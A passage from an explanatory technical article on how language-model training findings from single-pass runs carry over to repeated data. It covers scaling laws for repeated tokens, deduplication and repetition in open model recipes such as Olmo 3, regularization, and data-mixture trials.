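# Which findings from single-pass training hold for models trained on repeated data

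## Single-pass and multi-epoch training, and what is used today

A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a document and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In training, the network receives a batch of documents and makes this prediction at every position. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the batch. An optimizer then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss on that batch. For a large model, these steps repeat until it has processed trillions of tokens.

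Developers can supply those tokens in two ways. In single-pass training, which theorists call online training, the model sees each example only once. Multi-epoch training repeats the data, and each full pass through it is an epoch. Much of what researchers know about how networks learn comes from single-pass experiments, often on artificial data that a program can generate without limit. Language models are increasingly trained on repeated text, so it matters which of those findings hold only when the data is never repeated.

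Take a corpus of 1,000 documents with 1,000 tokens each. The number of unique tokens, U, is one million. A model that goes over the corpus four times has a repeat count R of 4 and processes D = RU = four million training tokens, with four exposures to each document. When only part of the data repeats, the bookkeeping changes. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, write f for the fraction of training tokens that come from the repeated subset and R_sub for the number of times the model sees that subset, which gives

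U = D(1 − f + f/R_sub).

With D still at four million, f at 10% and R_sub at 10, the subset holds 40,000 tokens and U is 3.64 million. The average token appears 1.1 times, but each token in the subset appears ten times.

Suppose one training document contains a four-digit locker code with random digits. A model that has never seen the code can do no better than giving each digit a probability of 1/10, for a loss of 3.3 bits per digit, or about 13 bits for the code. After several exposures, the model might give each correct digit a probability of 0.9, which lowers the loss on the code to about 0.6 bits. This is memorization, which means learning information about a particular training example beyond the patterns that example shares with others. Learning that four digits usually follow the words "locker code" is generalization, because it also helps on documents that were not in the training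 set. Held-out loss, the loss on text that the developer kept out of training, falls when the model learns this general pattern but not when it memorizes the code, because the loss on the digits of someone else's code is still about 13 bits.

### Why a single pass is special

In single-pass training, the loss on each new batch also estimates the test loss. The weights at step t depend only on the batches before t. If batch t is a fresh random draw from the same source, the weights carry no information about it, and its expected loss equals the expected loss on held-out text. The training and test curves therefore match, apart from sampling noise. Memorizing a detail that appears only once, such as a locker code, doesn't lower either curve, because the detail never comes up again.

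The guarantee covers only the loss on a batch measured before the model updates on it. The update lowers the loss on that batch, so if it is measured again later, it will usually be lower than the loss on unseen text. A model can therefore memorize something from a single exposure without the single-pass loss curve showing it.

The argument for single-pass training depends on each example being new to the model. By the second exposure, the weights already depend on the example, so its loss reflects both generalization and recall, and memorizing its details now lowers the training loss. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) includes small experiments on 10 to 100 million unique tokens of web text, in which training loss keeps falling while held-out loss reaches its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rises. *Requential Coding* (2026) derives a guarantee on held-out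 loss from how far a model can be compressed. For repeated training on 100 million tokens, that guarantee is strongest after about one epoch and then weakens. The two results are compatible, since a guarantee can weaken long before the measured loss gets worse. They also suggest that a gap between training and held-out loss doesn't by itself mean repetition is hurting the model, because held-out loss can keep improving for several passes while training loss falls faster.

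Another complication is double descent, in which error falls, rises and then falls again as model size, data or training time grows. The rise typically comes near the point where the model has just enough capacity to fit all its training examples exactly.

### Four kinds of repetition

"Repeated data" covers quite different practices. The simplest is another pass over the whole corpus, but even this varies. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) shuffles the text between epochs, whereas the theory in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* assumes the same batches in the same order every epoch.

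Developers also repeat a subset of the data on purpose, usually because they think it is better than the rest. Training may then cover less than one epoch of the whole corpus while repeating some documents many times.

Web training data contains accidental repetition because pages get copied, crawlers visit the same site twice, and many pages share boilerplate. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open language models built at the Allen Institute for AI. After basic filtering, the team had 38.7 billion web documents. Exact matching identified 67% of these as copies. A search for near-identical documents then removed 23% of what remained, and a third step cut repeated passages that made up 14% of the remaining text. This left 9.7 billion documents.

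*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) points out that such cleaning is never complete, since near-duplicates, filled-in templates and pages with the same content get through. *OPEN-1B* (2026), the record of a fully documented training run, shows how this makes single-pass and multi-epoch training harder to tell apart. Its developers trained on 400 billion tokens from a mix of about 450 billion, so each source completed 0.89 epochs and no document was used twice. But two of the sources are filtered collections of web text, and the developers did not remove near-duplicates between them, so the run counts as single-pass but probably repeated some text.

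Reworded copies are the hardest to count because a paraphrase or translation shares few exact word sequences with its original, so software that looks for matching text will miss it. Whether such a copy acts as a repeat seems to depend on the model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) took 1,000 documents and compared the weight changes that each document would cause with those from an altered version that kept its meaning, such as a translation or a copy with light changes to the surface of the text. The larger and stronger the model, the more closely the two changes pointed in the same direction. Early in training, a document's gradient was hardly more similar to that of its altered version than to that of an unrelated text, because language and letter case dominated. If that pattern extends to the largest models, a corpus that is effectively free of repeats for a small model contains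 repeats for a large one.

### Repetition in published recipes

Olmo 3 is the best-documented case of deliberate partial repetition. Its developers drew a training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens from a pool of 9.31 trillion. That total is less than one pass over the pool, but the mix repeated data from some sources.

| Source in Olmo 3 | Tokens in pool | Tokens in mix | Mix ÷ pool |
|---|---|---|---|
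| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Encyclopedias and textbooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

The 0.55 for web pages is an average, and some pages were used far more often than others. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web text into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 bands of quality. For each topic, they fitted a curve that sets how often each band repeats, rising with quality to a maximum of seven. In the example they print, the worst 40% of the text is dropped and the best 5% appears seven times. They also avoided repeating any whole domain more than about four to seven times. They chose to repeat the best text because of trial runs in which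 they needed 250 billion tokens from a pool of one trillion. In those runs, taking the best quarter once worked less well than taking several copies of the top 5% and filling the remainder with single copies. The repetition in Olmo 3 did not come from a shortage of text, since trillions of tokens in the pool went unused.

Full repetition is also in use. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe Loopie, a pair of open models with 6 and 20 billion parameters. (The loop in the name refers to running each layer of the network twice, not to repeating data.) The first stage of training made four passes over about 570 billion unique tokens of high-quality web text, about 2.28 trillion tokens in all, though elsewhere the paper gives 3 trillion for this stage. They had found in earlier work that repeating good text can beat a single pass over a larger but worse corpus. The second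 stage draws on a pool of about 1.26 trillion tokens, including about 197 billion tokens of web documents that another language model had rephrased. These documents come from the same family of web data as the first stage, so some probably appeared in training four times in their original wording and once more in paraphrase.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a coarser version of the same approach. The model's developers trained for several epochs on the best and the synthetic tiers of their web data and left out the large medium-quality tiers.

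### How much text there is

The usual reason for expecting more repetition is that human text is finite. *Will we run out of data?*, a 2024 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, estimated the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It remains the standard reference, and Chai and Xiong still cited it in September 2026. The estimate excludes text too poor to train on. It also counts repeated use of the same text, because the finding that models tolerate several epochs had raised it by a factor of two to five. The distinct text would then be somewhere around 60 to 150 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's 80% interval for when developers will have used the whole stock ran from 2026 to 2032. The date comes earlier if they train smaller models on more data than is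 optimal for a given amount of computing, which makes the models cheaper to run.

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* goes further and states that the good public corpora are already exhausted, which forces developers into multi-epoch training. The open recipes support the milder claim that text passing a strict filter is scarce, and developers choose how strict to make the filter. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* draws on a public crawl of 240 trillion tokens and its filtered version, which holds 5 trillion. A developer who wants 10 trillion tokens can loosen the filter or train on the filtered text twice. Olmo 3, Loopie and the German-English model all chose repetition, at least in part.

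### What the closed laboratories do not say

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish how many unique tokens their current models were trained on, how many tokens the models processed in total, or how often any source was repeated. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card describes a "proprietary mix" of web text, public and private datasets and synthetic data, and lists deduplication among the cleaning steps. The model may still have seen text repeatedly, because developers can repeat data after deduplicating it. The Olmo 3 team deduplicated aggressively so that they could then add repetition where they wanted it.

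The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the form for it has no field for the number of passes over the data. The form, set by the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), also does not require the exact mix of sources. For text, a provider ticks one of three size bands, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, found GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only 3 billion parameters all in the top band. The research group AIAL assessed 38 of the summaries for *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and gave most of them a C for transparency.

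Developers who release a model's weights don't necessarily publish the figures needed to work out repetition either. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 open releases. The documentation gave adequate figures for the size of the training data in 37 cases, but an adequate breakdown by domain in only three. As the Olmo 3 table shows, readers can learn very little about repetition from a total without a breakdown.

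### Two comparisons and four verdicts

To say what repetition does, one has to say compared with what. Chai and Xiong set out two baselines, both with the same model size N as the repeated run. The data-matched baseline trains for one epoch on the same U tokens. It answers the question of a developer who has no more text and wonders whether to keep going. The compute-matched baseline trains once on D fresh tokens, so that the two runs take equally many steps, and it shows what the developer loses by not having new text. Chai and Xiong write this loss as

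ΔL = L(N, U, R) − L(N, D, 1),

where L is held-out loss after R epochs over U unique tokens. They also express the value of a repeated token as a fraction of a fresh one:

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U),

where U_eq is the amount of fresh text that would have brought the model to the same loss in one pass. Suppose four epochs on the million-token corpus end at the loss that 2.8 million fresh tokens would have reached. The three million repeated tokens then did the work of 1.8 million fresh ones, and η is 0.6. That run beats the data-matched baseline and loses to the compute-matched one, so "repetition helps" and "repetition hurts" are both true of it.

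Neither baseline completely isolates the effect of repetition. A repeated-data run trains for longer than a single epoch on the same data, and it uses less varied data than a run on fresh data. This also complicates comparisons of measures other than loss. If a study finds more memorization after four epochs than after one, the cause may be repeated exposure, longer training, or both, and only a fresh-data run of equal length can help separate them.

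Findings from single-pass training fall into four categories when tested against repeated data. A finding holds if the same effect appears at about the same size. It holds with a correction if the effect survives but a number or condition has to change, as when a rule about training tokens works again once repeated tokens are counted for less than fresh ones. It fails if the effect disappears or reverses. It is untested if nobody has run the comparison, even if the extrapolation is plausible. The same categories apply in reverse to findings that came from heavy repetition, such as grokking, in which generalization appears long after the model has fitted its training examples. For those, the question is whether the effect also appears with fresh data.

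## Scaling laws: what a repeated token is worth

A scaling law predicts a model's held-out loss from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Developers fit one to many small runs and then use it to plan a large run that they can afford only once. The best-known law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

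L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, or adjustable weights, in the network, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too small a model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too few tokens. Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so under a fixed budget, more parameters mean fewer tokens. Minimizing the loss L at fixed C makes the best N grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at about the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this is because α and β are nearly equal, and that the best ratio of tokens to parameters therefore stays almost constant. The ratio is usually given as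 about 20 tokens per parameter.

The law assumes a single pass. Hoffmann and colleagues used training loss in place of test loss because their corpora held more tokens than the models processed. In their runs, D is both the number of tokens processed and the number of unique tokens. When text repeats, the number processed is RU and the number of unique tokens is U, and the formula doesn't specify which to use. Using RU treats a repeated token as equal to a fresh one, while using U treats it as worthless. For a few epochs, a repeated token's value lies between these two, as one would expect.

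### A discount on repeated tokens

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, kept the form of the law and changed what counts as data. They trained about 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs, always repeating the whole corpus. In place of D they put an effective amount of data,

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*)),

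with a fitted constant R* of about 15. Each further pass adds less than the one before. Four epochs give D′ = 3.7U, so the three repeated passes do the work of 2.7 fresh ones, which makes the value of a repeated token, η, about 0.9. Sixteen epochs give 10.5U, and no number of epochs can take D′ past 16U. They discounted parameters in the same way, since a model far too large for its corpus gains little from the surplus.

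"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" is the source of the rule of thumb that training on the same text for up to four epochs is nearly as good as training on fresh text. In its largest comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained on 178 billion fresh tokens. A model with 4.2 billion parameters also showed no significant drop in performance on 19 language tasks when trained for up to about four epochs.

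Discounting repeated tokens can lower their predicted value to zero, but not below it. Suppose a model trains on D tokens, of which U are unique, and each repeated token is worth a fraction η of a fresh one. If η is between 0 and 1, the effective data U + η(D − U) is between U and D. Single-pass loss falls as data grows, so the predicted loss must lie between the loss after one pass over D fresh tokens and the loss after one pass over U. No η in this range can therefore account for a run that ends with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text.

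Of the 80 repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a one-epoch run on the same unique tokens, 21 ended with a higher loss, by up to 3.21 bits per byte. (Bits per byte is the loss divided by the text's length in bytes, which makes it comparable across tokenizers.) When they forced a discounted-data law to fit these 21 runs, it stopped fitting the others. The exponent β rose from 0.19 to 1.04, and the law predicted a loss of 1.79 for a fresh-data run whose measured loss was 1.28.

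Muennighoff and colleagues wrote that their formula does not model harm from excess epochs or parameters, and they expected suitable regularization to prevent that harm.

### An added penalty

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every repeated token in full and charge for the repetition separately:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(RU)^β + P·(R − 1)·N/U.

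When R = 1, the last term is zero and the law reduces to the single-pass law. As R grows, the data term shrinks more and more slowly while the penalty keeps growing, so the loss first falls and then rises. The penalty is larger when the model has many parameters per unique token, because it has more room to overfit.

They fitted this law to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs on as few as 50 million unique tokens. On the multi-epoch runs, the penalty explained 95% of the variance in loss with a single constant, P, while the discount explained 58%. A version with four constants explained 99%, and in that version each extra epoch does more damage than the last. The penalty also fitted the published runs of Muennighoff and colleagues better than their own formula did.

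A law can fit finished runs well and still lead to a poor choice of model size and epoch count, so Lovelace and colleagues also used each law to choose both, then trained the resulting model. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the single-pass law gave 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, and the trained model reached a perplexity of 20.4. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.) The discounted law gave 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, with a perplexity of 19.3. The penalty gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, with a perplexity of 17.7.

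That result contradicts the earlier advice to put extra compute into epochs faster than into parameters. Lovelace and colleagues trace the conflict to an error in the single-pass baseline, which accounted for much of the apparent effect of repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken the constants for the single-pass part of their scaling law from the experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues, but those constants explained only 71% of the variance in their own one-epoch runs. Refitting the constants raised this to 99%, nearly eliminated the discount on surplus parameters, and reversed the advice.

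The single-pass law therefore keeps its form on repeated data but needs a term for repetition. When training runs for more than a few epochs, that term must be able to raise the loss.

### Measuring the value directly

Chai and Xiong measured the value of a repeated token directly, rather than inferring it from a fitted law, by training models on fresh data alongside those on repeated data. They did 175 runs on web text, covering every combination of five model sizes (23 to 361 million parameters), seven training budgets (5 to 300 tokens per parameter) and five epoch counts (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16). Every repeated run has a compute-matched baseline, and each model size has a measured one-epoch curve from which they could read U_eq.

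A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one at every budget. After that, its value depended heavily on the budget. At 5 tokens per parameter, the average value of a repeated token fell to zero or below by eight epochs, while at 300 tokens per parameter it was still about 0.65.

The cost relative to fresh data turned out to depend on a single combination of the counts:

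ΔL = 0.0203 · z^1.07 bits per byte, with z = (R − 1)N/U.

This z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter, a ratio that also appears in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty. N has to include the embeddings, which store a vector for each token in the vocabulary. They make up 53% of the smallest model and 15% of the largest, and leaving them out creates a spurious effect of model size. When they are included, the law accounts for 96% of the variation among the 113 runs in which repetition raised the loss by more than the noise, which Chai and Xiong put at 0.002 bits per byte.

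They also define a critical epoch count, R_c, at which repeated tokens are on average worth half as much as fresh ones:

R_c ≈ 2.7 · (D/N)^0.24.

Here N excludes embedding parameters. The measured R_c was about four to five epochs at budgets of up to 20 tokens per parameter, and 10 to 12 at 300. R_c grows with the budget because the harm from repetition falls quickly as unique data per parameter increases, while the benefit of using fresh data instead falls slowly.

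If we ignore the difference between the two ways of counting parameters, a model with 300 million parameters that makes four passes over 1.5 billion tokens processes 20 tokens per parameter, or 6 billion in total. It has 5 unique tokens per parameter and 3 extra epochs, so z = 0.6 and repetition adds 0.0203 × 0.6^1.07, or about 0.012 bits per byte, to the loss. Models of roughly this size in Chai and Xiong's experiments have a loss of around 1 bit per byte, so this is an increase of about 1%. R_c is 2.7 × 20^0.24, or about 5.5. Four epochs is below that, so the repeated tokens are still worth more than half as much as fresh ones.

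A repeated token can lose up to half its value even when the model's loss is only 1% higher than with fresh data, because the single-pass curve is flat at this point and even billions more fresh tokens would lower the loss only a little. "Nearly as good as fresh data" therefore describes the loss fairly but overstates how much fresh text the repeats replace.

The same formula shows what happens when the epochs or the model grow:

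| Parameters | Unique tokens | Epochs | z | Predicted cost (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 1.5 billion | 4 | 0.6 | 0.012 |
| 300 million | 1.5 billion | 8 | 1.4 | 0.029 |
| 300 million | 1.5 billion | 16 | 3.0 | 0.066 |
| 1.2 billion | 1.5 billion | 4 | 2.4 | 0.052 |
| 1.2 billion | 6 billion | 4 | 0.6 | 0.012 |

Chai and Xiong combined this penalty for repetition with a single-pass law to find the best number of parameters and epochs for each compute budget when the corpus is fixed. Both should grow roughly as the square root of compute until the loss stops improving near R_c. With 1 billion unique tokens, that point is at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs. Up to that point, ignoring the repetition penalty when choosing parameters and epochs would raise the loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte, because the loss surface is flat around the optimum.

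### Whether larger models tolerate fewer epochs

Xue and colleagues (2023) reported that repetition harms larger models more, while other earlier results suggested that size hardly matters. The last two rows of the table show how both can be right. A larger model trained on the same corpus has fewer unique tokens per parameter, so z rises, but z stays the same if the corpus grows with the model.

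Chai and Xiong gave every model 1 billion unique tokens in one experiment, and the epoch count with the lowest loss fell from 15.3 at 127 million parameters to 3.6 at 2 billion. In a separate experiment with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, it stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 on web text across seven sizes from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, but fell from 3.1 to 2.5 on code. They also fixed the total training tokens per parameter and filled half the budget with a subset that the model saw eight times. This repetition raised the loss less in larger models, by 0.022 bits per byte at 1.2 billion parameters compared with 0.032 at 45 million on web text. Part of that decline comes from the embeddings, which make up a smaller share of a large model.

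The results also depend on each study's baseline. Xue and colleagues held the corpus fixed, so z rises with model size. In their four-epoch comparison, Muennighoff and colleagues trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, where z is about 0.6 and repetition does little harm. In studies that repeat a tiny subset many times, z is very large for that subset and the reported damage is substantial.

Qin and colleagues (2026) find that a repeated token loses value as the number of tokens per parameter rises, the opposite of what the grid shows. Chai and Xiong point out that Qin and colleagues inferred this value from a fitted law. Where the single-pass curve is flat, an error of a few thousandths of a bit in the loss produces a large error in the equivalent amount of fresh text. The two groups also regularized their models differently, which could also explain the conflict, and nobody has yet run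 the comparison that would separate the two explanations.

The counts also omit the timing of repeats and the type of text, both of which matter. With the model, corpus and number of epochs fixed, Chai and Xiong raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte by showing each portion of the data several times in a row instead of once per epoch. Changing the order of the portions within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01. Predictable text such as code also tolerates fewer repeats than prose. Setting the same limit on epochs for a whole corpus is therefore crude, especially if the corpus mixes code and books.

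### What theory explains

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression, which is simple enough for proofs. The model learns to predict a number as a weighted sum of its inputs, and the numbers in the training data contain random noise. The paper defines the effective reuse rate as how many times larger a fresh dataset would have to be for one pass over it to match R epochs on the original dataset. In the notation above, this is U_eq/U, or 1 + η(R − 1).

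They prove that when R is much smaller than log U, the reuse rate is almost exactly R, so a repeated example is almost as good as a new one. When R is much larger than log U, the rate levels off at a value proportional to log U. The error formulas show why. With few epochs, the error above the unavoidable minimum is proportional to log(RU)/(RU), so it depends only on the total number of steps, RU. With many epochs, it is proportional to 1/U. The remaining excess comes from noise in the U examples, which further passes over them can't average out. For data in which some features are common and most are rare, as words are in text, the limit on the reuse rate grows as a power of U instead of a logarithm.

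They tested the idea on a language model with 0.3 billion parameters, trained for 100 epochs on 0.2 to 2 billion unique tokens. They recorded when the reuse rate dropped to 75% of the number of epochs. This happened after 4.8 epochs on 500 million tokens, 5.2 on 1 billion and 5.8 on 2 billion. The number of epochs grows slowly with dataset size, and on the fitted curve a tenfold larger dataset adds fewer than two.

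The title's claim needs two qualifications. First, the logarithm depends on a constant learning rate (the size of the optimizer's steps), which developers usually lower during training. Yan and colleagues show that with suitable decay, the reuse rate in their basic regression setting stays below a fixed bound however large the dataset is. Second, their language model had a fixed size, so a larger dataset meant more unique tokens per parameter. When Chai and Xiong let the model grow with the data, the best epoch count on web text barely changed. For language models, the evidence so far favors a narrower claim, that a dataset can be repeated more when it is larger *relative to the model*.

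In the regression theory, heavy repetition ends up useless but not harmful, because the learning rate is retuned for every number of epochs. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* addresses the harm. It analyzes models that pass their input through a fixed random transformation and train only a final layer, and it asks what happens when several such models learn from the same data and average their predictions. With K models, the expected test loss is

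shared error + (individual error − shared error)/K.

Individual error is the expected squared error of one model. Shared error is the part that different models have in common, which comes from the data and from what none of them has learned. In the case the paper solves, which has noiseless data and as many parameters as examples, individual error eventually grows as the square root of training time while shared error stays bounded. The late rise in loss is therefore variance between models, and averaging K models divides that variance by K. An ensemble can often train longer before its loss starts to rise, though how much longer depends on how the target function is spread over the features.

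That equality between parameters and examples is the point at which double descent typically peaks. Away from it, this kind of growth levels off in the theory. Language models have no reason to sit exactly there, so the result is better read as an explanation of how late overfitting can arise than as a forecast of when it will. The accompanying language-model experiments do agree on the remedy. On 100 million tokens, an average of four models beat one model of twice the width by 0.16 nats per token at the same compute. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

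### What regularization and ensembles recover

The penalties above all depend on the training recipe. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With the usual settings, training for too many epochs or using too many parameters raised the loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of epochs for each.

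They then increased weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so makes it harder for the network to fit individual examples. The best value for their largest models was 3.2, more than 30 times the usual 0.1. With this tuning, the loss fell steadily as models grew, and adding ensembles lowered it further. For each recipe, they estimated the loss at unlimited size and how much more unique text the standard recipe would need to match that loss.

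| Recipe, with 200 million unique tokens | Loss (nats per token) | Data saving at that loss | Data saving of the best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | – | – |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 (limit) | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 (limit) | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

The last column is safer to rely on because it doesn't require extrapolating to infinitely large models. The best settings for ensemble members, about twice as many epochs and half the weight decay of a model trained to stand alone, also fit the theory of late overfitting. Each member overfits more, but averaging removes much of the damage.

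An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but a single model can be trained to keep much of its advantage. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one model of the same size as each member on that text and the original data. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

The 17.5-fold saving in data that they report for continued training needs caution. They continued training an existing model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and an ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% across three mathematics benchmarks. A single model that followed the reference recipe on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. But nearly two fifths of the improvement on the 4 billion tokens came from a smaller batch size, which raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5% before any repetition, and the baseline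 on 73 billion tokens did not get that change. Weight decay did not help in this setting.

Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P, the constant in their repetition penalty, from 0.023 to 0.007, or by about 70%. The higher setting also made one-epoch models worse at every budget, so it helps only when data is scarce enough. With 250 million unique tokens, they estimate that it becomes the better choice above about 3 × 10^18 operations.

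Differences in regularization explain an apparent conflict over model size. Chai and Xiong found that, for a fixed corpus, growing the model eventually stops helping within the range of their grid, whereas Kim and colleagues saw steady improvement. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so their constants probably overstate the harm from repetition for a well-regularized model, and they say the constants may shift. Muennighoff and colleagues expected regularization to prevent this harm, and they were largely right, though it took far stronger regularization than developers normally use.

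### How far the numbers reach

Most of this evidence comes from models with at most about 2 billion parameters, far below the largest models in use. That gap may matter less if one extrapolates in z rather than in parameter count. In the first training stage of Loopie, the open model that made four passes over 570 billion tokens, z is about 0.1 even for the version with 20 billion parameters. This is well inside the range that Chai and Xiong measured, and under their law repetition raises the loss by about 0.002 bits per byte, which is no larger than their noise threshold. Large models with long training runs tend to have many unique tokens per parameter, so a few epochs raise their loss only slightly.

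The model itself, however, is 55 times larger than the largest one on the grid, and the published fits differ on how model size affects the penalty from repetition when z is fixed. If parameters and unique tokens both grow tenfold, the penalty hardly changes on Chai and Xiong's grid. Their fit to a separate set of runs on mixed text has a size factor that would reduce it by about two thirds. The four-constant law of Lovelace and colleagues would triple it with ordinary weight decay and leave it almost unchanged with strong weight decay. All of these fits describe small models well and diverge only when extrapolated.

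The 8.7-billion-parameter run of Muennighoff and colleagues allows a rough check of the newer laws, because it is larger than any run used to fit them. Repeating data raised its measured loss by 0.5%, or about 0.012 nats per token if its loss was near 2.3, as a refit of the single-pass law to their runs implies. The one-constant penalty predicts an increase of 0.014 and the four-constant version 0.039. Chai and Xiong's law gives about 0.03, assuming four bytes per token. The corpora, tokenizers and recipes all differ, so the simplest law's close match may be luck. Still, the predictions are within about a factor of three of the measured increase, and all are too high.

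There is decent reason to expect that models well beyond 2 billion parameters can train for four epochs over a large corpus with only slightly higher loss than on fresh data. Muennighoff and colleagues note that Galactica, a model with 120 billion parameters, trained for 4.25 epochs with its validation loss still falling. No comparable model was trained on fresh data, so this result shows that the extra epochs helped but not how they compare with fresh data. The evidence is much thinner for 10 or more epochs at that scale, where the laws differ most and the choice of weight decay matters most. Chai and Xiong also measured only held-out loss, which need not track every ability or behavior a developer cares about.

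## Choosing a data mixture from small trial runs

Developers have to decide what share of the training tokens each source should supply, such as web pages, code or encyclopedias. Comparing many mixtures at full size would take too much compute, so they compare them in short runs, usually with smaller models, and use the best one for the large run. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe in *Olmix* how this worked for Olmo 3. They train a "swarm" of models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens in different proportions. They then fit a regression that predicts performance from the proportions, and solve for the mixture with the best predicted performance. For m sources they recommend at least 3(m + 1) trial runs, so 24 topics need at least 75 runs.

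Small trial runs can help predict how data mixtures will rank in larger models. When Chen and colleagues trained small and large models on the same mixtures, the ranking at 30 million parameters correlated at about 0.9 with the ranking at 1 billion. Some developers use a simpler design, such as the one in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), where every trial takes half its data from the previous large run's mixture and half from the source being tested.

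A mixture sets each source's share of the training tokens, but how many times the model trains on a source also depends on the length of the run.

### How the repeat count drifts

If a source has U_sub unique tokens and supplies a fraction f of the D training tokens, the model goes over it

R_sub = f·D/U_sub

times. A source with 1 billion tokens and a 10% share appears once in a trial of 10 billion tokens. In a run of 160 billion tokens, the same share means 16 passes. The trial measures what the source is worth when it is fresh, and the developer then applies the answer to a run in which most of its tokens are repeats.

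Even with a large pool of data, a mixture can repeat the most valuable subsets too often. The developers of the Laguna models had about 27 trillion unique tokens, yet the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) lists such repetition as one of two problems with a mixture they had designed by hand.

*Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the drift moves the best mixture. The researchers combined WikiText, about 117 million tokens from Wikipedia's best articles, with web text that never repeated. They trained models of five sizes, from 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters, for five different lengths of training. At every length, they tried different shares of WikiText, in steps of five percentage points, to find the one that gave the lowest loss on held-out WikiText. The table gives their results for the largest model, with the number of passes calculated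 from the formula above.

| Training tokens | Best WikiText share | Passes over WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 2.0 |
| 468 million | 70% | 2.8 |
| 935 million | 30% | 2.4 |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 4.8 |
| 3.74 billion | 15% | 4.8 |

When the run became 16 times longer, WikiText's best share of the mixture fell from 100% to 15%, while the best number of passes over it rose only from 2 to about 5. A developer who used the best share from the shortest trial would train the final model only on WikiText, for 32 passes.

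This example is more extreme than a real case would be because Zhou and colleagues scored the models only on WikiText, so there was no reason to include web text in a short run. A developer who also cared about performance on web text would probably not have picked 100%. The drift should still be in the same direction, because a longer run uses up a small source whatever the test is.

Small trial runs can mislead in the same way about how strictly to filter for quality. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) sorted web text by quality and mixed one band at a time with unfiltered text. Up to about 5 billion training tokens, the band between the 95th and 99th percentiles gave the lowest loss. Beyond that, the larger band between the 90th and 99th did better. By 30 billion tokens, the larger band had reached a loss of 2.33, against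 2.80 for the top 1%, which contained only 26 million tokens. A trial of 3 billion tokens would therefore have led to a filter too strict for a run of 30 billion.

### Shrinking the source to match

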